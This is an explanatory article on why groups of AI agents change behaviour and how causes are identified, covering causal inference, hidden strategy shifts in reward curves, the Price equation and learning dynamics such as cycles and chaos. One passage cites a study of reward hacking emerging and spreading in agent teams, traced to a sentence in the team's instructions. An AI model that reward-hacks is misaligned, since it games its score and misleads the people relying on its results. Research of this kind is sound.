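# Explaining why groups of AI agents change their behaviour: what metrics and logs show, and how causes are found

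## What counts as explaining a change in a group of agents?

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out in pursuit of a goal. A multi-agent system is a set of agents whose actions affect one another's situation or results. Examples include the players in a simulated team game, the pricing programs of rival shops, and a dozen chatbot-like programs that divide up the work on a software project. The behaviour of such a group sometimes changes, as when a team that used to guard its own base starts attacking, or coding agents that passed most of their tests begin to fail them. The people who run the system can usually see that something has changed. Explaining the change is harder, partly because "why did it change?" combines several questions, and a correct answer to one may not help with the others.

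### Learning agents and language-model agents

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and the network's weights (a very large set of adjustable numbers) determine what it computes. A strategy is a recognisable pattern of behaviour that a policy produces, such as defending a base. People usually name strategies by watching agents act, so they can give the same name to the behaviour of two policies with quite different weights.

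Many agents acquire their policies by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a score. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, sets out the standard scheme. At each time step t the agent observes the state of its environment and acts; the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward r_t. The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

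G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1.

Training adjusts the weights so that actions that led to high returns become more likely. When several agents share an environment, the next state and each agent's rewards depend on the actions of all the agents.

The other common kind of agent runs on a large language model, a neural network that has learned to predict text. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a loop in which it receives an observation, retrieves relevant material from its memory, reasons, plans, acts through an external tool such as a search engine, and writes the result back into memory. In teams of these agents, one agent often directs the others. In the "agent swarm" that *SwarmBench* (2026) defines, this agent, called the orchestrator, plans the work and creates subagents during the run, giving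 each its own role, model, tools and starting text. The membership of the group may therefore differ from one run to the next.

Where a change can be found depends on how the agents adapt. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learners with language-model agents. Reinforcement learners update their weights as they interact, so the policy itself changes. Language-model agents normally keep fixed weights during a run and adapt only through their context, the text they currently have as input, so the new behaviour may disappear if that context is removed. If a language-model agent acts differently from one day to the next and nobody has swapped the model, either its inputs changed or the difference is due to chance, since these models usually pick their words partly at random.

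The two settings overlap. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to train the orchestrator of its Kimi K2.5 system, which can create up to 100 subagents. During that training, such a team is a group of language-model agents whose policies change.

Researchers probably can't deduce a model's behaviour from how it was built, so they have to observe it and run experiments. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), behaviour includes both the text a model produces and the actions it takes to produce that text, such as running code. The book adds that someone who knew everything about a model's architecture and training data might still be unable to predict its responses in different situations.

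### What the operators usually have

Most operators track an aggregate metric, a single number that summarises many agents, steps or runs, usually mean reward or success rate. This shows them that performance changed, roughly when, and by how much. But Grupen notes that changes in behaviour are difficult to identify from reward and similar measures alone.

A log records the messages, actions and tool calls in a run, along with their times. An operator can use it to establish who did what and in what order. A full trace also stores each agent's entire input at each step, so the operator can see what an agent was responding to and, in principle, give it the same input again.

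Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logging tools record each agent's own activity well but the links between agents less consistently. They argue that recording what happened at both ends of an exchange is not enough unless the log also shows who was dealing with whom. They also found that a detailed record of operations may not contain the reasons for an action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that even when every agent's actions are logged and legible, working out what happened across the whole system can overburden a human reviewer.

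Even a perfect trace, read by a reviewer who never tires, would still lack something. To see what is missing, we have to ask what an explanation is.

### Why this rather than that

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews philosophical and psychological research on explanation. Its central finding is that people who ask "why P?" want to know why P happened rather than something else, Q. Philosophers call P the fact and Q the foil. People often leave the foil unstated, but whether an answer is good depends on it. For example, "because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would have been just as good a reason to do that.

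A question about change already includes a foil, which is the earlier state. Miller takes one form of this question from the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber: why does this object have property P at one time, but property Q at another? *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) separates questions of this type, where both events occurred in different situations, from questions whose foil is hypothetical. When a team of agents changes its behaviour, the foil is its earlier behaviour, which operators may well have logged.

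The question of why a team changed its behaviour can be ambiguous, because the answer depends on the comparison. When a team stops defending its base and starts attacking, one person may ask why it attacks now when it defended last week, while another asks why it attacks when a second team with the same training still defends. "Because its opponents got worse at guarding their own base" may satisfy the first person, but if both teams faced the same opponents, it doesn't explain the difference between them. Miller credits the philosopher Peter Lipton with the point that the fact (what happened) and the foil (what it is compared with) should have largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. If somebody changed the model, the tasks and the size of the team between two weeks, an operator who compares those weeks will find many differences and have no way to tell which of them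 explains the change in behaviour.

Finding a difference is only part of explaining a change. Calling that difference the cause means claiming that the behaviour would not have changed without it. This is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if one thing had been different. Even a complete trace cannot show that outcome, because it records only what did happen.

### Three levels of causal question

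In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them. The levels are, roughly, association (which things occur together), intervention (what happens if someone changes something) and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different). Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

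An invented team of two shows the difference. A coder does programming jobs, and an adviser reads each job first and sometimes sends the coder a hint. In March the team succeeds on 81% of its jobs, in April on 68%. Over the same period the share of jobs with a hint goes up from 32% to 50%. And in April the jobs with a hint succeeded less often than the jobs without. The adviser looks guilty. Here are April's 1,000 jobs, split by difficulty:

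| April jobs | With a hint | Without a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 of 100 succeed (90%) | 360 of 400 succeed (90%) |
| Hard | 200 of 400 succeed (50%) | 30 of 100 succeed (30%) |
| All | 290 of 500 succeed (58%) | 390 of 500 succeed (78%) |

The bottom row shows association. In Pearl's notation, P(success | hint) = 0.58 and P(success | no hint) = 0.78. Both figures are correct, and they are useful for prediction because a job that gets a hint is more likely to fail. But the rows above show that hints do no harm on easy jobs and help considerably on hard ones. The adviser sends most of its hints on hard jobs, which fail more often. Difficulty is a confounder, a common cause of two things that makes them vary together even if neither causes the other. It also explains the decline, since hard jobs rose from 20% of the work in March to 50% in April while both agents behaved exactly as before.

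Now for intervention. What would happen if the operator made the adviser send a hint on every job, or on none? Pearl writes this with a "do", to mark that someone sets the value from outside instead of watching it arise. With half the jobs hard:

P(success | do(hint)) = 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70

P(success | do(no hint)) = 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60

Hints raise the success rate by ten points, and stopping them would lower April's rate from 68% to 60%. An experiment could measure this effect directly by deciding at random, for each job, whether to send a hint. The calculation above uses the log instead, by taking the success rate at each level of difficulty and weighting it by how common that level is. This works only if the log records difficulty and difficulty is the only confounder. Pearl points out that in a simple three-variable case like this one, the data cannot confirm that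 there are no other confounders, so that assumption has to come from knowledge of the system.

The third level concerns a single run. On one hard job in April the adviser sent a hint and the coder failed. Would the coder have succeeded without the hint? Even a perfect experiment leaves this open. It would establish that hard jobs succeed 50% of the time with a hint and 30% without, and at least two stories fit those figures:

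- Hints never hurt. Of all hard jobs, 30% succeed either way, 20% succeed only with a hint, and 50% fail regardless. The failed job would have failed anyway.
- Hints help on some jobs and mislead on others. Then 50% succeed only with a hint, 30% succeed only without one, and 20% fail regardless. Of the jobs that failed with a hint, three in five would have succeeded without it.

So the chance that the hint spoiled this particular job could be anywhere from 0% to 60%, and tossing more coins will not narrow the range.

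*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that data from one level of the hierarchy almost always leave the answers at higher levels undetermined. Its example is a drug in an invented population where 74% of those who take it survive, against 32% of those who do not. The drug looks helpful because doctors prescribe it mostly to patients with a natural resistance to the disease. In fact, only 25% would survive if everyone took it, against 40% if nobody did. Of the patients who went without the drug and died, about 2% would have lived had they taken it.

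*Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) recounts the philosopher Tim Maudlin's objection that the line between the upper two levels is blurred, because the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning. Pearl replied that the two levels still differ strongly in a technical sense. Maudlin may be right about the definition, but the line seems worth keeping in practice. Coin-toss experiments can't settle which of the two stories about hints is right about who spoiled the job, because every such experiment would have the same result under both.

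Ferrarotti and colleagues note that researchers can approximate a counterfactual by replaying the interactions of language-model agents with a changed prompt. This is an advantage over medicine, where nobody can go back a month and withhold a drug from the same patient. The counterfactual is approximate, if only because random events may turn out differently in the replay.

### Five questions under one "why"

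Apart from its level, a question about a change has a target. People who ask why a group changed may want to know any of these:

- When did the behaviour change?
- Which agent made the difference?
- At which step of the run?
- Which rule or message brought it about?
- Through what mechanism did the cause work?

Grupen separates similar questions about learning agents, such as when a division of roles appears during training and how much one agent's cues influence its teammates.

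A correct answer to one of the five questions can leave the others unanswered. In the invented team, the date of the change is easy to find, because performance fell between March and April. But "Which agent?" has no good answer, because neither agent did anything new. An operator who insists on naming an agent will wrongly name the adviser.

Which agent caused a failure and which step caused it are also separate questions. A lazy agent, which leaves the work to its teammates throughout a run, may be the reason a team does badly even though it made no mistake at any particular step. Other runs contain a decisive error, a single mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success, but the failure shows up in a step taken by a different agent, which may have acted sensibly on what it received. Qi and colleagues describe how one misrouted message or invented fact can pass through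 many rounds of interaction until the original cause is hard to see.

Sometimes a rule explains the change, and no agent is meaningfully at fault. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, traced a difference in cheating between lone agents and teams to one sentence in the team's instructions. A group can also change in a way that no agent intended. Miller cites an example from the researchers Kass and Leake about a city's rising crime rate. Although each crime is deliberate, no criminal intends the rate to rise, so someone could know every criminal's motive and still not have explained the increase.

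Mechanism is the question people most often wrongly assume they have answered. Suppose the coin-toss experiment has shown that hints raise success on hard jobs by twenty points. The hints may work because of the information in them, or because any message makes the coder read the job a second time, in which case a blank message would work as well. The operator can tell which by comparing hints with blank messages, but not by comparing hints with no message. Pearl treats how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step as a separate question. The answer matters when the operator replaces the coder with a newer model that always reads the job twice. If the hints helped only by prompting a second reading, the adviser is no longer useful, and the operator could not have predicted this from the original experiment.

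## What do reward curves and success rates hide?

A reward curve plots a group's average return during training. Very different behaviours can produce the same curve or success rate. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that behaviour has stayed the same, and a falling curve doesn't show which agents changed their behaviour, if any did.

### One curve, many behaviours

Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Rewards*, trained three simulated agents on a map with three hills. The agents start at the centre, equally far from each hill, and each earns reward by climbing any one of them. The researchers trained the team from scratch 50 times and compared two runs that ended with similar returns. Agent 1 had settled on the same hill in both runs, but agents 0 and 2 had not. Three agents can settle on three hills in 27 ways. If two of these earn the same reward, researchers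 can't tell from the return which one a team has learned.

Behaviour can also change within a single training run. In the standard example, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with boxes and ramps that the agents could move and lock in place. Hiders earned 1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers earned the opposite. Neither team earned a reward for touching a box or a ramp.

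At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building forts out of boxes. Another 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to use ramps to jump into the forts, and after only 10 million more, the hiders started locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. By 380 million games, the seekers were climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the fort, a trick known as box surfing. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

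Omidshafiei and colleagues cite this as a case where behaviour changed greatly while the reward curve stayed smooth. An average over the two teams would have been even less useful. Apart from a penalty for leaving the play area, one team's gain was always the other's loss, so the average would have stayed at zero. The separate team curves did not consistently reflect changes in strategy either. Baker and colleagues note that the hiders' reward kept falling after they had discovered the defence against box surfing, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

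To follow the strategies, the researchers tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. Fort building, for example, appears as a rise in locked boxes before the seekers are released. But somebody has to think of such statistics before they can be tracked. The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, so box surfing surprised them, and it raised box movement only slightly.

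Later studies have found similar gaps. In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained simulated prey that lost a point for colliding with a predator and received small penalties for moving or hitting a wall. Nothing in this reward concerned grouping, but the prey herded together in open space with predators, flocked in open space without them, and swirled when walls confined them.

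A success rate can be uninformative for a long time at the start of training. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) describes a simulated battle in which agents learned to move and attack, and then more advanced tactics, often well before their first win. Agents trained by a standard method still behaved more or less at random. The success rate doesn't show this difference until one of the two groups wins, because until then it is zero for both.

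Language-model teams with similar scores can also work very differently. *ForestBench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of organising such teams on 844 tasks, and accuracy varied only from 53.1% to 56.9%. The most accurate arrangement, in which agents debate their answers, used 3,227 tokens (word-sized units of text) per run, while another, AutoGen, used 1,783 and scored 55.1%. In a third, AFlow, about a sixth of the agents' actions duplicated the content of other actions, while the debating agents produced no duplicates. *AgentWorld* (2026) points out that a team can even succeed often while one agent does all the work.

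Even for a single agent, a success rate of 50% could mean that it solves the same half of its tasks every time, or that it solves every task half the time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object to relying on one metric partly because it ignores this kind of consistency, and they propose twelve measures instead. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

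### Finding changes in behaviour without rewards

One way to look for a change is to analyse the returns more closely. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a detector that smooths episode returns, tracks how much the smoothed values vary, and raises an alarm when the recent pattern differs from the earlier one. It works with any learning algorithm but can only detect changes that affect the returns.

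Omidshafiei and colleagues analysed behaviour without using rewards. Their method, Multiagent Offline Hierarchical Behavior Analyzer (MOHBA), uses trajectories, each of which records every state of the environment and every action by every agent in one episode. The researchers pool trajectories from many runs and many points in training, with no label for the policy that produced each one.

The method then summarises each trajectory with latent variables, which are unrecorded quantities that a model has to infer. One joint latent, ω, represents what the group is doing together, and one latent per agent, α_i, represents what agent i is doing. Each latent is a short list of numbers. Neural networks called encoders take in the whole trajectory and produce a probability distribution for each latent.

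Another network then reconstructs the actions by predicting each agent's action a_i at each moment from the current state s and the agent's latent α_i. The latents get their meaning from this reconstruction. In the hill-climbing task, the agents start from the same place in every run, so the starting state doesn't show which hill an agent will choose. The network can predict the first moves well only if α_i carries that information.

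Training adjusts all these networks to maximise the following quantity, averaged over the stored trajectories τ:

J = Σ log π(a_i | s, α_i) − β [ Σ D( q(α_i | τ), p(α_i | ω) ) + D( q(ω | τ), p(ω) ) ]

The first sum is high when the reconstructed policies π give high probability to the actions the agents took. D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the weight of the two D terms. The first D term compares what the encoder infers about an agent from the trajectory, q(α_i | τ), with what the joint latent alone would predict, p(α_i | ω). Keeping the two close ties each agent's behaviour to the group's. The second D term keeps the joint latents near a mixture of bell curves, which encourages them to form separate clusters.

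Trajectories with similar latents form a behaviour cluster. To find changepoints, the researchers save trajectories at regular intervals during training and follow their latents in order. A jump from one cluster to another means that behaviour has changed, and the separate α_i show which agents' behaviour changed.

In one two-agent game, both agents receive a reward of 1 at each step if both are in region A, or if one is in A and the other in B. They receive nothing if both are in B or if either is outside the two regions. Over 50 training runs, MOHBA found three main joint clusters, one for each rewarded combination. In one run, the pair kept flipping between two of these clusters. Agent 0's latent stayed the same while agent 1's kept changing. Agent 0 must have been in A, because only then is agent 1 rewarded in either region. The reward is the same in both, so a detector that uses only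 returns could easily miss every one of these flips.

The researchers also tried the method on agents they had not trained. They took four saved stages of the hide-and-seek agents, which OpenAI had labelled "running and chasing", "fort building", "ramp use" and "ramp defense", recorded 100 trajectories from each, and shuffled them. MOHBA's clusters matched the human labels well. This was probably easier than finding an unlabelled change in a continuous run, because people had already picked out those four stages as distinctive. The two-level design also improved prediction more than clustering. In the hill-climbing task, MOHBA's error in predicting actions was 1.3, against 6.9 for a version without the per-agent latents, but the two versions' clusters were about equally tight.

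MOHBA can show that behaviour changed, roughly when, and in which agent, but not why. Agent 1 in the two-agent game may have switched regions because of random exploration, or because small updates to its network moved it towards one region and then the other. The clusters would look the same in either case. The timing of a change is only as precise as the interval between saved trajectories, and saving them often enough can take a lot of storage. A person still has to work out what the agents in each cluster are doing.

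### When the average falls and no agent has changed

So far the average has stayed still while behaviour changed. The reverse can happen too. Suppose an operator tracks how often the agents in a large group cooperate, and the mean rate falls from 0.50 to 0.30. Here are two ways this could come about:

| | Before | After, case one | After, case two |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cooperators | 50% of agents, rate 0.9 | 25% of agents, rate 0.9 | 50% of agents, rate 0.5 |
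| Low cooperators | 50% of agents, rate 0.1 | 75% of agents, rate 0.1 | 50% of agents, rate 0.1 |
| Mean rate | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In case one, no agent has changed, but low cooperators have replaced some of the high cooperators. In case two, the membership is the same, but the high cooperators have become much less cooperative. The coder and adviser in the previous section resembled case one, except that the mix of jobs shifted rather than the mix of agents.

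Some researchers now report more than the mean cooperation rate. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, also measures how much behaviours differ from one another. Such a measure would help distinguish the first two cases, because the standard deviation of the agents' rates ends at about 0.35 in case one and 0.20 in case two. In a third possible case, nobody leaves, but half of the high cooperators drop from 0.9 to 0.1. The group then has 25% of its agents at 0.9 and 75% at 0.1, exactly as in case one, although this time a quarter of the agents have changed drastically. Even a complete snapshot of the agents' rates would look the same in both cases, so the operator has to follow each agent over time to tell them apart.

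The Price equation makes use of that knowledge. George Price derived it around 1970 to describe natural selection, and Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes it as:

Δz̄ = Σ (Δq_i) z_i + Σ q_i′ (Δz_i)

Here z_i is the cooperation rate of type i, q_i is that type's share of the group, and z̄ is the mean rate. A prime marks the later value, and Δ is the later value minus the earlier one. The first term, called the selection term, is the part of the change that comes from changes in the types' shares. The second is the part that comes from change within types, which in this example is change within agents.

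Case one:

- Selection: (−0.25 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = −0.20
- Within agents: 0

Case two:

- Selection: 0
- Within agents: (0.5 × −0.4) + (0.5 × 0) = −0.20

Which term the third possibility falls under depends on how q_i′ is defined. Frank stresses that q_i′ is the share of the later group that derives from the original members of type i, whatever those members are like now. The agents that began as high cooperators still make up half the group, and their average rate is now 0.5, so the whole −0.20 falls in the second term. An operator who re-sorted the agents into "high" and "low" each week would have put it in the first term and wrongly concluded that membership had changed.

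The equation therefore requires the cooperation rate and group share of each agent or type at both times, and a link from each later member to an earlier one. The link is easy to make if agents persist and keep the same identifier, but much harder for a language-model team whose orchestrator creates new subagents in every run. The operator might link subagents by role or by starting prompt, and the two choices can give different answers. The equation can't be used to choose between them, because it holds exactly however the members are linked, even arbitrarily.

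### Why this is still bookkeeping

The Price equation doesn't explain why cooperation fell, but it narrows the search for a cause. In case one the operator should ask why high cooperators left, and in case two what happened to the ones that stayed. Critics have called the equation a tautology. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) agrees that it predicts nothing, but defends it as a general definition of selection.

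When shares and rates both change, the split between the two terms also depends on a choice of weights, and the data give no reason to prefer one choice over the other. Suppose the high cooperators shrink to 25% of the group and their rate falls to 0.5, so that the mean drops by 0.30, from 0.50 to 0.20. The equation as written weights the shift in shares by the old rates and the change in rates by the new shares, which gives −0.20 for selection and −0.10 for change within agents. It is equally correct to weight the shift in shares by the new rates and the change in rates by the old shares, which gives −0.10 for selection and −0.20 for change within agents.

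Frank (2026) points out in *Causal attribution by the chain rule* that this kind of split is pure algebra. Demographers use the same one to divide the difference between two populations' death rates into one part for their ages and another for their death rates at each age. The split has a causal meaning only if someone adds assumptions, including a choice of what to hold fixed in the comparison.

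An experiment with language-model agents shows how the selection term could mislead an operator who took it for a cause. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems to populations of 20 agents that ran on the same model and differed only in their prompts. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency, earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong, and paid 1 for every token it wrote. At the initial average of 309 tokens, an agent lost 209 units a round and was bankrupt by the fifth. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with altered copies of the most profitable ones. No agent had memory, feedback or information about the payment rule. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

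This market charged agents only for tokens, but accuracy fell too because the agents that wrote more were also more accurate (a correlation of 0.81). A Price calculation for accuracy would therefore almost certainly give a negative selection term, which an operator might misread as the market punishing right answers. When Pilgrim and colleagues instead fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer and made tokens free, accuracy rose to 94%.

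The copies also differed from their parents, and the equation would count that difference in its second term. To check whether rewriting the prompts could by itself have lowered accuracy, the researchers ran a third version in which they removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random. Accuracy in that version rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but rewriting would have had to lower accuracy to explain the collapse.

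## Why can learning agents change strategy when nothing outside them has changed?

In the simulated market, accuracy fell because of a payment rule the researchers had chosen. Learning agents can also change strategy while the rules, the environment and the membership of the group all stay the same. Each agent learns to do well against the others as they currently behave. When one agent changes its behaviour, the others face a different problem, and what they have learned may stop working. When they adjust, the first agent's problem changes too. Researchers call this co-adaptation. In hide-and-seek, for example, seekers had little use for ramps until the hiders learned to build forts.

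Language-model agents can adapt to each other without any change to their weights. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had pairs of agents, all running on the model Kimi K2, write programs that played simple games for them. Each match had ten rounds, and before writing its next program, an agent could read its opponent's program from the previous round. Some agents copied what they read, while others added countermeasures or tried to exploit weaknesses. Suppose an agent drops a trick in round six because its opponent blocked it in round five, and the opponent blocked it because the agent had used it in round four. The change in strategy then results from both agents' earlier choices, with no outside trigger.

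### The replicator equation

The simplest mathematical model of co-adaptation is the replicator equation, which comes from the study of natural selection:

dx_i/dt = x_i [ f_i(x) − f̄(x) ]

Here x_i is the share of a population that uses strategy i, f_i(x) is the average payoff of that strategy against the current mix of strategies x, and f̄(x) is the average payoff across the population. A strategy's share grows when its payoff is above the population average and shrinks when it is below. Because f_i depends on the mix, the shares can keep changing even if the payoff rules never do.

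The same equation describes a simple kind of reinforcement learning, where x_i is the probability that a single learner chooses action i. The learner keeps a score y_i for each action, adds the action's reward to that score, and chooses action i with probability e^(y_i) / Σ e^(y_j). If it updates its scores in very small steps, y_i grows at the rate f_i, and differentiating the probability formula gives the replicator equation. This requires the learner to know the average reward every action would have earned, including actions it didn't choose, and to forget nothing. Agents with large neural networks don't meet these conditions, so for them the equation shows possible behaviour but can't be used to forecast it.

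### Rock-paper-scissors

Imagine a large population of agents that meet at random to play rock-paper-scissors. A win earns 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If r, p and s are the shares playing rock, paper and scissors, then rock earns s − p on average, because it beats scissors and loses to paper. Likewise, paper earns r − s and scissors earns p − r. Say that the population starts with 60% playing rock:

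| | Shares (rock, paper, scissors) | Payoffs (rock, paper, scissors) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock at its peak | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0, +0.4, −0.4 | 0 |
| Paper at its peak | 20%, 60%, 20% | −0.4, 0, +0.4 | 0 |
| Scissors at its peak | 20%, 20%, 60% | +0.4, −0.4, 0 | 0 |

Because rock is so common, paper gets the highest payoff and spreads. Scissors then does well and spreads, which brings rock back. Under the replicator equation, the product of the three shares stays constant (here, 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024), so the population repeats the same closed loop forever. As in hide-and-seek, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the average payoff stays at zero while most of the population changes strategy again and again.

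Paper spread because rock had become common. Rock had spread because scissors was common, and scissors had spread because paper was common before that. Each of these explanations is causal. For example, paper grows only while rock is more common than scissors, so it would not have spread if someone had kept rock less common than scissors. But the same kind of claim holds at every point in the cycle, so there is no reason to call any one point the origin.

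A better answer depends on which alternative the operator has in mind. If the operator asks why the agents play paper now when they played rock earlier, a good answer is that rock had become more common. If the operator asks why the agents keep rotating instead of settling down, the answer is that the payoffs let every move be beaten by another and that the moves were unevenly represented at the start. If a third of the agents had started on each move, all three moves would have earned zero and their shares would not have changed.

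This happens with people too. *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) found persistent cycles in groups of people who played the game repeatedly against random opponents.

### Cycles and chaos

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that this behaviour is typical of a family of learning rules in certain two-player games. The learners favour the actions with the best payoffs so far, with a penalty that stops them from committing to one action too quickly. The replicator equation is a special case of these rules. In the games, one player's gain is the other's loss, and both players use all their actions in some Nash equilibrium, a state where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. From almost any starting point, the players return arbitrarily close to where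 they began, infinitely often, even if they use different penalties. The proof assumes continuous time and exact average payoffs.

The same learners do very well on regret, a standard measure of how much less a player has earned on average than it would have with the best fixed strategy. After time t, their regret is at most a constant divided by t, so it can approach zero while their behaviour never settles.

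Learning can also be chaotic, meaning that it follows fixed rules but never repeats itself, and tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, simulated two players who each learned rock-paper-scissors by the replicator equation, with a tie giving one player a small gain and the other an equal loss. When a tie was worth 0.25 and the first player began by playing rock half the time, learning was chaotic if that player initially played paper 1%, 2% or 3% of the time, but regular at 4% or 5%. Over time, each player's payoff still averaged its equilibrium value, although it strayed well away from that value at individual steps.

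When the two players' payoffs from a tie added up to less than zero, the players shifted from mostly rock to mostly paper to mostly scissors, and stayed with each move for longer and longer. An operator could easily mistake one of these long spells for the end of learning.

Learning agents are less likely to settle on stable strategies when there are more players. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) generated games with random payoffs and let players learn from experience. Players with short memories converged to a single stable outcome. Among players with long memories, those with opposed interests mostly ended up in cycles or chaos, while those with shared interests settled into one of several stable outcomes. In competitive games, the range of conditions under which learning failed to settle grew roughly with the square root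 of the number of players.

That last result comes from an approximate calculation for games with a very large number of actions. The calculation shows where stability ends but doesn't distinguish cycles from chaos, so the researchers used simulations for that. The simulated games were small, with 50 actions per player in two-player games and four in five-player games. Some runs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled, again without any outside trigger.

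One might expect agents with the same interests to be safe from this, but Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, proved otherwise. In their model, a very large population repeatedly chooses between two routes, and each route gets slower as more agents use it. If all agents learn at the same rate a, the share x on the first route becomes

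x′ = x / ( x + (1 − x) e^(a(x − b)) )

in the next round, where b is the share at which both routes are equally slow. Take b = 0.6 and a current share of 70%. With slow learning (a = 2), the share moves to 66%, closer to balance. With fast learning (a = 20), it drops to 24% and then jumps to 99.8%, because nearly everybody flees the crowded route at once.

Bielawski and colleagues proved that when the routes differ in travel time, fast enough learning always leads to chaos, even if agents learn at different speeds. Averaged over time, the share of agents on each route still converges to its equilibrium value. But the average travel time is higher than at equilibrium, so in this case tracking it would reveal a problem.

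### Starting conditions and random seeds

Defining a cause as something without which the change would not have happened works poorly for chaotic runs, because almost any small difference early on would have altered what the agents were doing much later. If they switched strategy at step 40,000, nearly every earlier event, including a rounding error, meets the definition, which leaves too many causes to explain the switch.

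A more useful question is what makes such switches frequent, which an operator can answer by comparing many runs with different settings. In the route example, slower learning would stop the swings, so the learning rate is a cause in a sense that matters to someone who wants to prevent them. Randomness in the agents' behaviour is another possible cause, though it can also make switches less frequent. Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023) found in *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game* that adding mistakes to simple learning rules can produce cycles and chaos, but can also suppress chaos and lead players to equilibrium.

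Even when learning settles, the outcome can depend on starting conditions. Suppose two agents each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If they go to the same concert, the agent that prefers it earns 3 and the other earns 2, but if they go to different ones, both earn nothing. Going to the same concert is stable, whichever one it is. If the agents choose one composer slightly more often early on, that difference tends to grow, because each agent does better by matching the other. In a training run, the early difference may come from the random seed, the number that fixes all the program's random choices. Two teams with identical code but different seeds can end up with different conventions and the same total reward.

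The seed then correctly explains why this team chose Bach while another chose Stravinsky, but this explanation offers no insight, because nothing about that number favours Bach. The payoffs separately explain why the team sticks to its convention.

### Explaining a shift by its incentives

Rock-paper-scissors is easy to analyse because its payoffs are known. For most groups of agents, nobody can write the payoffs down, but researchers can estimate them by simulation. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys more than twenty years of work on this approach. Researchers pick a small set of strategies, run the simulator many times for each combination, and record the average payoffs in a table. The table defines a simplified game, in which they can look for equilibria or use the replicator equation to see which strategies would spread.

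Their running example has three agents bidding for three goods, one after another. Each agent bids a fixed fraction of what a good is worth to it: 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. From 10,000 simulations of each combination, an agent's average payoffs include these:

| The other two both bid | Payoff for bidding 0.3 | Payoff for bidding 0.5 | Payoff for bidding 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |
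| 0.5 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| 0.3 | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |

Suppose learning agents in this auction began by bidding 0.7, moved to 0.5 and ended at 0.3. The payoffs in the table can explain this. Against high bidders, a bid of 0.5 earns the most. Once the others bid 0.5, a bid of 0.3 earns very slightly more, and its advantage grows as they bid lower. The agents' incentives shifted because their own bids changed, while the auction stayed the same.

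To study a shift during training, an analyst can treat saved versions of the agents as the strategies to compare. Wellman and colleagues describe an analysis of 56 versions of the chess program AlphaZero saved during training. The version from 86% of the way through ranked fifth, above several later ones. To explain a shift in strategy, the analyst can check whether the old behaviour scored higher than the new one against the opponents of that time but scores lower against the current ones.

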